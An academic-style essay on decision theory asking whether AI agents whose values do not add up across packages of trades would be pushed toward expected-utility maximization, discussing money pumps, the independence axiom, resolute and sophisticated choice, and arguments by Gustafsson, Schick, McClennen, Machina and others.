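# Whether AI agents that value packages would be driven toward expected-utility maximization in practice

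## Package values and the question to be judged

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and decision theory. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Several writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will come to choose this way whatever their designers intended, because a clever trader can lead an agent that chooses any other way through a series of deals that leaves it poorer without gaining anything in return.

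That argument adds up the values of individual deals, but some agents value a whole set of trades, or a whole plan, at more or less than the sum of its parts. Such an agent may turn down a series of deals even though it would have liked each one alone. Whether a real AI system would keep such values is a separate question, since training, competition, limited computing power or a chance to rewrite itself might gradually remove them.

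### Expected utility and the money pump

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the theory with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory puts utilities in place of the pounds, to measure how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the objective chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

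EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The agent need not actually carry out this sum. An expected-utility maximizer, in the sense that matters here, is an agent whose choices rank options by the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility function over outcomes, however it arrives at them.

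A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over prospects can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
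- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in the place of A. It makes no difference what C is.

The usual defense of the axioms is a money pump, a sequence of offers in which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates the simplest one with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. The candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more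 prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each switch. After three switches, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. The pump also relies on the assumption that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another will pay at least a small amount for it. Gustafsson builds more elaborate pumps against agents that violate completeness or independence, and some of these pumps work even if the agent knows the whole sequence in advance and reasons backward from its end.

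### The package principle

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to this reasoning in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The dean's profit depends on a piece of addition. Suppose the candidate values each switch, taken alone, at $30. Three switches at $20 each then look like $90 of value for $60. But $90 is the value of the three together only if, for any two deals A and B,

v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

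and likewise for longer lists. This is the package principle: a set or sequence of deals is worth the sum of what each deal is worth alone. A candidate who looks at the three switches together can see that they lead back to the same contract, and may set their joint value at nothing. At $60 the package is then a plain loss. The candidate can turn it down and still hold every one of the preferences between single contracts that made the separate switches attractive.

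The dean, of course, does not offer a package. The offers come one at a time, and by the third the other two are history. Schick's answer was that the same assumption returns in another form, because the pump now requires the candidate to value each new deal as if the earlier deals had not happened. For someone who has already made two switches, the value of the third is

v(third, given the first two) = v(all three) − v(first two)

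If the package principle holds, the whole cycle is worth $90 to the candidate and the first two switches are worth $60, so the next deal is worth 90 − 60 = $30 and the candidate pays the $20 price. Without the principle, the next deal could have any value. For example, a candidate who values both the whole cycle and the first two switches at zero values the next deal at 0 − 0 = $0, so they refuse to pay $20 and the pumping stops.

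The result depends on the second of those zeros. The first two switches have turned a full professorship into an associate one, which the candidate likes less. If that counts as a loss of $30, the third switch is worth 0 − (−30) = $30 again, so the candidate pays after all. Even refusing the third offer would not recover the $40 already spent. Seeing that the cycle is worthless is therefore not enough to protect an agent, because it also matters how the agent handles a sequence of choices, for instance whether it predicts its own later choices or settles on a plan and keeps to it.

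Values that fail to add up are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. This person might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win the price of a newspaper, but not both, because losing both would mean walking. The example comes from the related debate over Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Philosophers use them to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and this argument also assumes that the values of separate bets add up. One reply is to state the bets in utilities instead of dollars, but that only helps if utilities add up across bets, which is the point in dispute.

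Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, offers a better defence. It treats the sure loss as a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that the agent values the same option differently under two descriptions. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The bettor exploits it by selling the agent the option at the higher value and buying it back at the lower. But Armendt grants that it is not irrational to value different things differently, and Schick's candidate can reply that a switch on its own and a switch that completes a circle are arguably different things. The candidate would be inconsistent if they priced the third switch at both $30 and nothing in the same circumstances, but a candidate with settled package values does not do that.

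### Three cases that are easy to confuse

How far an agent departs from expected utility depends on what its package values range over.

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's records to a new database. Doing nothing is worth 0, and so is copying the records without switching the company's software to the new database. Switching without copying breaks the software and is worth −5. Doing both is worth 10, although the parts sum to −5, so the package principle fails badly. Yet the agent can satisfy all four axioms, because it has a utility for each complete course of events and can average over those utilities when it is unsure how a step will turn out. Its value is a package value across time, meaning that it applies to a combination of events that happen one after another in a single history. Such a value is compatible with expected utility over whole histories. The same is true of the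 bus passenger, whose utility for money drops sharply below $2.

Package values across chance are different. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both options now risk getting nothing and $3 million is the better prize. Both choices sound sensible. But if the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), while the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), or equivalently ½u($3M) > u($1M). No utility function over sums of money can satisfy both inequalities. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side, so the person has violated independence.

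The Allais paradox is the most famous example of this pattern. Imagine a lottery in which one of 100 tickets will be drawn, and 89 of them pay the same whatever the agent chooses. For the other 11, the agent chooses either $1 million on every ticket or $5 million on ten of them and nothing on the last. Many people take the safe option when the 89 tickets pay $1 million, but many of the same people take the gamble when the 89 pay nothing. Their choice on the 11 tickets depends on what the 89 would have paid, even though only one ticket is drawn. A package value across chance likewise makes the value of one branch depend on what another branch would have held.

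Some agents with cyclic or incomplete preferences protect themselves by taking their past trades into account. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still has none when the Boston trip costs a dollar. If the traveller were indifferent between the two free trips, the one-dollar charge would make them prefer Austin. It doesn't, so their preferences have a gap, which violates completeness. They might swap the free Boston trip for Austin, then swap Austin for the one-dollar Boston trip, and end up with something worse than they started with. To prevent this, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can reason backward from them, it can follow this rule without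 acting against any preference. In the example, refusing the second swap goes against no preference, because the traveller didn't prefer the one-dollar Boston trip to Austin.

A cyclic agent gives up more for the same protection, because at some point it has to refuse a contract it prefers to the one it holds. The agent doesn't need a special value for any package in either case. It remembers what it has passed up and chooses accordingly. Gustafsson rules this out in his money pumps by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach.

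### What counts as an outcome

Bales gives an example that could make the whole discussion pointless. An agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have cyclic preferences, but it may equally prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. On the second description, its preferences don't violate transitivity.

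Any behaviour can be described as expected-utility maximization. If each action an agent took is assigned positive utility and every other action zero, the agent turns out to have maximized expected utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point against arguments from coherence (the usual name in AI safety for conformity to the axioms), and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise argues that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above every other. An agent that values packages across chance can also be described as maximizing expected utility, if "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had a certain million" count as two outcomes.

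The prediction that an agent will become an expected-utility maximizer is empty until someone specifies the list of outcomes. Bales concludes that one must restrict both the utility functions and the probabilities that the agent might have, since enough freedom in either can fit any behaviour. Gustafsson also needs a restriction, and proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Gustafsson then argues that rationality does require indifference between a soured contract and the same contract "when you could have kept" the better one, so an agent cannot defend its choices by counting these as different outcomes. This restriction may serve for a theory of rationality, but it is not much use for forecasting what a machine will do, because an AI system may well treat two outcomes as different even where a philosopher can show that it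 shouldn't.

A forecast needs a list of outcomes that is chosen independently of the choices it is meant to explain and stays the same before and after the supposed change. For the database agent, the list might cover the final state of the records and the money spent, or it might also include the order of the steps. Either list is fine, but the answers will differ. In the dean's office, no utility function fits the candidate's circular preferences if the outcomes are contracts and dollars at the end of the afternoon, but one always fits if the outcomes are whole afternoons.

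People use "becoming an expected-utility maximizer" for two different changes, which can be distinguished once the outcomes are fixed. Suppose the database agent stops caring about the whole job and starts valuing each step separately. It was already an expected-utility maximizer, and it has replaced a utility function over whole histories with a narrower one that adds up the values of the steps. The second change happens when an agent gives up a package value across chance and begins to satisfy independence. This changes the structure of its preferences, and it is the change that the axioms are about. Evidence that training or competition produces one of these changes is not evidence that it produces the other.

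The freedom to redescribe may be less worrying in practice than the logic suggests. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that an agent under pressure to become consistent will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, if it is indifferent to buying a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a rate of exactly twelve than to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of swaps. Bales suggests that studying current training techniques, or a general bias toward simple utility functions, might narrow the possibilities further. Both suggestions rely on substantive claims about how AI systems will turn out, and the argument was originally attractive because it seemed to need hardly any.

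### Irrationality and change

Whether an agent with package values is irrational is a separate question from whether it would change. Gustafsson's book addresses the first question and argues that rational preferences must satisfy at least completeness, transitivity and independence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the opposing view, drawing on arguments that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. Resolving this dispute would not settle what AI systems will do, because an irrational pattern of choice may persist as long as nothing penalizes it, and training can remove a rational one.

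The best defences of the money pump as a test of rationality weaken it as a forecast. A common complaint is that nobody is there to exploit the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a "sure loss" is a loss only if someone places and settles the bets, and an agent may never meet a skilled exploiter or may refuse to trade. Armendt responds that the story of the bettor dramatizes a flaw that exists whether or not anybody exploits it. That is a fair defence of the norm, but a forecast needs a loss that happens, or that the agent or its makers expect to happen, because otherwise nothing pushes the agent to change.

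Computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the published transcript of a talk on the paper, describes the mechanism. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses. Markets and natural selection act only on the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. An AI that inspects its own design can consider every weakness it might have and has a reason to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", so in the limit it behaves as a rational economic agent.

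Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, based his argument on optimization in general. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he takes up the fair question of why an AI would care about a formalism popular in textbooks, and answers that agents who depart from it end up worse off by their own standards. His Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts that if optimization is strong and general enough to eliminate behaviour that is clearly worse than some easily computed alternative, it should also eliminate any violation of coherence simple enough for humans to predict. This claim is more careful than people often take it to be, since it concerns what humans can foresee, other things being equal, and allows for violations too subtle for anyone to spot in advance. It also gives no reason to expect optimization to remove a package value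 that never leads the agent into a worse result.

No theorem makes either version certain. Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, in the sense of theorems showing that every agent either maximizes expected utility or is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own lights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function but does not address losses. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose that may be false of a given AI system. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast, likewise found that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility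 maximizer.

One can prove narrower results. Suppose that, for every pair of situations x and y, an agent has a fixed price P(x, y) that it would pay to move from x to y, and that the prices on a round trip never add up to more than zero. Then the agent cannot have a three-way cycle. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both positive, P(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise the prices for going from x to y to z and back to x would have a positive total. The proof is sound, but it assumes the package principle. It treats the price of a move as depending only on where the move starts and ends, not on earlier moves, and the amount the agent would pay for the whole trip as the sum of the separate prices. An agent of Schick's kind does not value moves this way, so the result does not apply to it.

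Even if separability and the other assumptions hold, the continuity axiom lacks a true money pump. Gustafsson finds only something close to one, and Bales explains why it falls short. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome however small the risk, even one in ten billion. That is strange, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. Thornley also doubts the money pump for completeness, while Bales is inclined to think it succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. After weighing the advantages and disadvantages to an AI system of being immune to exploitation, Bales makes the weaker prediction that exploitation will push advanced systems some way toward expected-utility maximization, mainly in the situations they are likely to meet.

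The effect of such a push depends on the agent. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold for an agent left to itself to change: it must be able to detect the pattern in its own preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to bother, it must treat the loss as a reason to change, and it must be able to change its preferences. An agent with package values could easily fail the third condition, since it may regard the money it spent as what it paid for a package it wanted. Similar conditions apply to anyone else with power over the agent, such as a developer, but it is less clear that coherence gives them a separate motive to change it. The developer mostly wants the agent's preferences to match the developer's own, which may also include package values.

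## How an agent with package values gets through a sequence of offers

The database agent needs only foresight to handle a series of choices. Suppose copying the records costs 1. If the agent considers only the next step, it will refuse to pay 1 for something worth 0 by itself, so it will never collect the 10 for the finished job. If it looks ahead, it will pay the 1, and it will have no reason to change its mind halfway because the switch is worth 10 once the records are copied. A trader therefore can't exploit an agent for valuing a package across time if the agent foresees the later choices.

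Package values that span different outcomes of a chance event are more troublesome because they can make an agent's preferences change once the event has happened, even if the agent fully accounted for it beforehand. Whether this leaves the agent worse off depends on how it chooses, so two agents with the same values can fare differently.

### A pump with numbers

Take an agent whose utilities are 0 for $0, 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million. It values a gamble that pays one prize with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, at r(*p*) times the utility of the prize, where

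r(*p*) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

An expected-utility maximizer would use *p* itself. The formula can be read as including a penalty for disappointment. If the prize has utility *u* and the whole gamble is worth V, then V = *pu* − (1 − *p*)V. The agent takes the ordinary average, *pu*, and subtracts V multiplied by the chance of ending up with nothing. Solving for V gives r(*p*) × *u*. There is no penalty when the prize is certain. When the prize is unlikely, the penalty removes almost half of the ordinary average, and that share is nearly the same for a 10% chance as for an 11% chance.

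Let A be a sure $1 million and B a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent's values are then

- A: 1
- B: r(10/11) × 1.15 = 0.958
- an 11% chance of A: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0582
- an 11% chance of B, which is a 10% chance of $5 million: r(0.10) × 1.15 = 0.0605

The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers an 11% chance of B to an 11% chance of A, which violates independence. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value B at 1.045 and prefer B to A in both cases.

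The Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* turns this pattern into a loss. The agent starts with the 11% chance of B. A trader offers to lock in that chance for a fee, which the agent would owe whatever happens next. If the agent declines and the 11% event occurs, the trader offers it A in exchange for B. If the event does not occur, the agent gets nothing. The agent knows all of this in advance. For simplicity, we subtract the fee directly from the values above.

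A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. It declines the fee because it sees no point in paying for something it already holds, and if the event occurs, it swaps B for A and gains 0.042. It has paid nothing, but from the start this course gave it an 11% chance of A, worth 0.0582, when it could have had 0.0605. A different trader can do it more harm. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that pays to move from A to B before the event and pays again to move back afterwards. With these numbers, the first payment could be as high as 0.0023 and the second as high as 0.042. If the event does not occur, the agent gets nothing for the first payment.

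Gustafsson holds that a convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole set-up, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

The sophisticated agent predicts its later choice and reasons backward from it. If it declines the fee and the event occurs, it will choose between A, valued at 1, and B, valued at 0.958, and it will take A. Declining the fee therefore gives it an 11% chance of A, which is worth 0.0582 to it. Locking in gives it an 11% chance of B, which is worth 0.0605 minus the fee. So it will pay any fee below 0.0023, which is just under 4% of what its holding is worth. But it could have kept the same 11% chance of B for free by declining both the fee and the later swap, so paying leaves it poorer by the fee whether or not the event occurs.

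The resolute agent compares whole plans at the start. Locking in is worth 0.0605 minus the fee, declining and later swapping is worth 0.0582, and declining and later keeping B is worth 0.0605. It picks the last plan and pays no fee. The difficulty arises in the 11% of cases where the event occurs and the trader offers a sure million. The agent must then refuse the million and keep a gamble, although it would value the same swap at 0.042 if it faced the choice in isolation.

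| Agent | Pays the fee? | Response to A for B | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | No | Accepts | 0.0582 |
| Sophisticated | Yes, up to 0.0023 | Never gets the offer | 0.0605 less the fee |
| Resolute | No | Refuses | 0.0605 |

At the start, the agent values refusing the swap 0.0023 more than accepting it. Multiplying the 11% chance of forgoing 0.042 by that amount gives a loss of about 0.0046, twice the highest fee, which would make resoluteness look like a mistake. But this calculation averages values across chance branches, which the agent does not do. Much of the dispute over resolute choice is about whether the agent's view at the start or its view at the moment of the swap should count.

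### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson's argument requires that the agent reason backward from its later choices, at least from those it can reach without already having chosen irrationally, and that it be willing to pay some small amount for whatever it strictly prefers. It also requires that paying a trader for something one could keep by walking away be irrational, and that a situation like the one above be possible. Finally, Gustafsson assumes that if some combination of preferences forces an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, the combination is irrational in every situation. This last premise doesn't carry over to a forecast of how agents will behave, because an agent pays the fee only if it meets such a trader.

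Even with all these premises, the pump rules out only outright reversals like the one in the example. To reach expected utility theory, Gustafsson also has to exclude an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between an 11% chance of each. The argument for this adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle.

The original Allais pattern needs a separate pump, because it implies no preference between A and B by themselves. In this pump, a fair coin decides which of the two Allais choices the agent will face, and in each choice the agent starts with the option it likes less. It would pay to switch whether the coin landed heads or tails. But switching in both cases would leave its overall chances of each prize the same as before, so it would only lose the payments. Foreseeing this, the agent pays a smaller sum in advance to avoid being offered the switches.

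All of these pumps depend on decision-tree separability. In the example, separability requires the agent to treat the choice between A and B after the event as it would if nothing had come before it. Without separability, the agent need not swap, so a sophisticated agent foresees no unwelcome choice and has no reason to pay to avoid one.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence and separability are closely connected. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state the result using two conditions. An agent is consistent if, in every decision tree, it follows a strategy that leads to the lottery it most prefers among those available. It is consequentialist if its choice at a final decision point does not depend on the tree in which that point appears. An agent that meets both conditions, and whose preferences are continuous and favour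 better odds of better prizes, maximizes expected utility.

The example illustrates the core of the proof. Offered A or B alone, the agent takes A. If it is consequentialist, it also takes A when the same choice comes up after the 11% event. If it is consistent, that choice must lead to the best lottery available, so an 11% chance of A must be at least as good as an 11% chance of B. That is false for this agent, so it cannot be both consequentialist and consistent. The resolute agent drops consequentialism, and the sophisticated agent drops consistency.

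Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* follows common usage in calling the sophisticated agent dynamically consistent, because it never departs from a plan it has made. This sense of "consistency" is weaker than the condition in Hammond's theorem, which causes some confusion. An agent can stick to its plans, ignore ruled-out branches and still violate independence if it is willing to settle for a plan worse than the best one available.

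### Refusing the last trade

A simpler defence is a rule against completing a money pump. The agent keeps a record of its trades and refuses any new trade that would leave it with something it could have had for less. This works well against the trader who charges twice. The agent pays to move from A to B, refuses to pay to move back, and ends up with the 11% chance of B that it wanted.

The rule helps much less against Gustafsson's trader. The payment that completes the pump is the fee at the start, so the agent refuses it. If the event then occurs, the rule allows the agent to accept A for B, since the swap is free and the agent never had a sure million before. It accepts and ends up at 0.0582, as the myopic agent did. Had the fee been 0.001, paying it would have left the agent with 0.0595, so the rule prevents exploitation but leaves the agent worse off by its own initial standards than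 paying would have. To do better, it would have to refuse the swap as well, which would make it a resolute agent.

Thornley's Caprice Rule, a rule for agents with incomplete preferences, forbids any sequence of trades that ends in something the agent likes less than the result of another available sequence. It therefore covers more than options the agent has already turned down. It improves on a policy of trading only for things the agent strictly prefers. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy, then trade anchovy for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between mushroom and anchovy or between anchovy and pepperoni. Under the simpler policy, it refuses the first trade and keeps the mushroom pizza when it could have had pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, it looks ahead, makes the first trade, and ends up with anchovy or pepperoni. Its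 preferences remain incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

But the Caprice Rule works by restricting choices that a gap in the agent's preferences leaves open, and the agent in the numerical example has no gap between A and B. At the start, it prefers an 11% chance of B to an 11% chance of A, so the rule requires it to keep B. But at the moment of the swap it prefers A by 0.042, so following the rule would mean acting against that preference. The rule may be enough for a system whose oddity is incomplete preferences, but one with package values across chance needs something stronger.

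### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Resolute choice is the obvious candidate, but Gustafsson argues in a chapter that it loses its appeal once someone explains what happens in the agent when the second offer arrives. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

The agent may still prefer A when the offer comes but keep B because that was the plan. Gustafsson regards this as irrational. The description of an outcome should already include everything the agent cares about, so if it prefers A all things considered, it has no remaining reason to keep B. The plan's advantage over having no plan was a good reason to follow it at the start, but at the moment of the swap the alternative is a sure million, which the agent prefers.

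Adopting the plan may instead have changed the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers B to A. The trader cannot exploit such an agent, but avoiding exploitation by giving up its original preferences does little to show that those preferences were sound. Gustafsson also points out that the original decision tree did not include the option of changing one's preferences. If we add that option at a cost higher than the trader's fee, the sophisticated agent goes back to paying the fee.

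Most of the other accounts are variations on these. A plan might make the agent unable to accept the swap, like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, but this too is an extra option at the start, and in the example it is what the trader is selling. The agent might have a second-order desire to be steadfast, but the axioms apply to its overall preferences, which should already include any such desire. It might care directly about keeping its word to itself, and rank "B, having kept the plan" above "A, having broken it". Gustafsson answers that merely having adopted a plan gives the agent no reason to care about it later, when the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. On the remaining account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. That can protect an agent whose preferences have gaps, but the agent in the example does prefer to deviate.

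This is a strong argument about rationality, but someone forecasting how AI agents will behave can accept most of it and still expect to find resolute machines. A program can carry out a stored plan without comparing A and B at the later step, and it is then unclear whether it acts against any present preference. Keeping to a plan has practical drawbacks, but it is not obviously irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

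A change of preferences matters more to the forecast. If the agent came to prefer B to A only while carrying out this plan, it would keep its package value, but if it came to prefer B everywhere, it would have moved toward independence, which is the effect the pump's inventors expected. This leaves open which change an agent would choose if it could rewrite itself.

### Replies from McClennen and Machina

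The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), judged principles by their results. On Lotito's account, he took from Hume the idea that a rule of choice is rational if it leads the agent to means sufficient for its ends. An axiom is then justified only if an agent that breaks it pursues its own aims less effectively than it could have. Separability fails this test in the example, because the resolute agent breaks it and keeps the fee, while the sophisticated agent respects it and loses the fee.

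McClennen also gave a condition for when one can expect an agent to carry out a resolute plan. He pictured the agent as a series of selves at different times who have to coordinate, and argued that resoluteness is feasible when abandoning it would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. The example meets this condition if one compares resoluteness with paying the fee. With resoluteness, the earlier self has 0.0605 instead of 0.0605 less the fee, and the later self has B instead of B less the fee, so it saves the fee even if it ends up with nothing from B.

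This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the later self can do better still by taking A, and by then nobody is asking for a fee. McClennen's condition explains why both selves would agree to the bargain, but not why the later one would honour it. Lotito, who applies the model to two players moving in turn, also finds that sometimes two different outcomes are better for both players than the sophisticated one, and mutual benefit doesn't determine which they should aim for.

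In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina instead objected that arguments of this kind assume consequentialism, which is separability applied to choices over time. An agent that violates independence has already rejected separability, so the arguments assume what they are meant to prove. As Gul and Lantto report the view, such an agent regards a risk it has run as something it has consumed, which still counts after the risk is over. The agent that reaches the swap has already faced an 89% chance of getting nothing, and it takes that risk into account when it chooses.

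In Machina's best-known illustration, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now ignored the fact that Benjamin could have won, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. She sensibly takes it into account and gives Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once they are treated as different, her choice is compatible with separability. Gul and Lantto also doubt that we can learn much about choice under risk from examples about fairness.

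The reply works for the mother, but it is harder to apply to the agent with the 11% chance of B. Applying it there means counting a million after a narrow escape as a different outcome from a million without one, and Gustafsson denies that a rational agent may care about that difference for its own sake.

Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism. It requires that if all of an agent's options at a later choice were available at the start, and its original favourite is still among them, then choosing that favourite again is acceptable. The agent has lost nothing it wanted and gained nothing new, so it has little reason to be disappointed or elated. They prove that for consistent agents with continuous preferences that favour better odds, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, the property that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either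 of them and any mixture of the two.

Betweenness is weaker than independence, and the agent in the example can satisfy it. The equation V = *pu* − (1 − *p*)V extends to gambles with several prizes if the agent subtracts the average shortfall below V, and for any fixed V the result is linear in the probabilities. Betweenness also doesn't force the agent to accept the swap. At the start, the agent could get an 11% chance of A or an 11% chance of B, but it couldn't get either outright, so the later choice includes options it didn't have before. Such an agent can be resolute without considering ruled-out branches every time.

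### One policy for every branch

A resolute agent has to adopt its plan at a particular time. One reader of *On The Independence Axiom* objected that this makes sense in toy problems, which have a clear beginning, but not elsewhere. For example, an agent that first considers the swap after the 11% event has no earlier plan to follow.

In a 2022 comment that the post quotes, Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, calls expected utility maximization a mistake. He says every argument for utility that he knows of assumes that once you make an observation, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. An agent could instead be "updateless", choosing one policy for all branches and continuing to judge that policy by the lottery it yields from the start, whatever the agent later observes.

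In the example, the best policy is to decline the fee and keep B. When the event occurs, the updateless agent works out which policy is best overall instead of comparing 1 with 0.958. It reaches the same answer as before and turns down the million. It behaves like the resolute agent but doesn't need to remember a commitment, because it can work out the best policy late and still follow it.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a couple, Alice and Bob. Bob wants to live in Boston more than Alice wants to live in Atlanta, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California that he would love. Because Bob would do so well in that case, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. He doesn't get it, and somebody proposes that they pay a penny to go to Boston instead. They decline because they still count the possible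 outcome in which Bob would have done well in California.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, concludes that decision-tree separability is wrong because agents must reject it to succeed in some decision problems. If so, the money pumps fail, and so does much of Gustafsson's chapter against resolute choice, which the essay says relies on the same principle. However, examples in which an agent gains by caring about other branches show that separability can leave an agent worse off, as McClennen also held, but they do not by themselves answer Gustafsson's question of why an agent that prefers A, all things considered, should keep B. An updateless agent has to answer that its preferences were over policies all along and that it has no separate preference for A at the later point.

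Updatelessness does not lead to package values across chance, either. Several readers of the 2026 post observed that an agent can choose among policies by expected utility, and updateless decision theory usually takes that form. Such an agent may violate separability at particular decision points, but its ranking of policies satisfies independence. With the example's utilities, it would prefer B to A with or without the 11% event. To behave like the resolute agent, an agent has to rank lotteries in a way that violates independence and apply that ranking to whole policies.

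### The 2026 debate and growth rates

*On The Independence Axiom* mainly argues that Hammond's conditions are sufficient for independence, but that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting both of them. An agent that sticks to the best plan and gives up consequentialism can violate independence without being exploited. The post at first made the same claim for sophisticated agents. Thornley commented that these agents, as usually defined, can be money-pumped because they sometimes settle for a worse plan than another available to them, and the author added a note conceding the point. Another reader then described a trader who keeps changing the incentives at the last step and charges the sophisticated agent each time to undo the change. A further comment pointed out that this works only because the agent assigns almost no probability to offers that keep arriving, and that anyone who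 is wrong that often will lose money.

Thornley had three other criticisms. First, the post counted several rivals to expected utility theory as evidence against independence, but some of them, such as cumulative prospect theory, are meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. Second, the post did not answer Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. Third, Allais preferences may not violate independence if extra disappointment makes getting nothing a different outcome. The author replied with the familiar objection that such redescription can rescue independence from any counterexample. A reader suggested testing the disappointment explanation by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. If people still showed the Allais pattern, anticipated disappointment could not explain it. Thornley knew of no such study.

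The author's answer to Gustafsson relies on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, under which an agent should maximize the long-run growth rate of its wealth instead of the average over many possible outcomes. According to the post, such an agent is resolute by nature. At every step it wants the best growth over the whole trajectory, so it doesn't act against its present preferences or change them.

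For bets that multiply wealth, this seems to be a mistake about what resoluteness involves. If wealth starts at W₀ and the bets multiply it by *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, then after *n* bets

ln W = ln W₀ + ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + … + ln *x*ₙ

The growth rate is the average of the terms for the separate bets. If every bet is an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 40% of the stake, the best stake is always a quarter of current wealth. Earlier or ruled-out branches don't affect that fraction, so the agent never has to turn down a bet it would accept if it were starting fresh. One commenter noted that an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth makes the same choices and satisfies independence by construction. Another asked for a case in which the growth-rate agent keeps to a plan that it would abandon if it reconsidered. Without such a case, the example shows only that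 consistent agents keep to their plans, which expected-utility maximizers also do.

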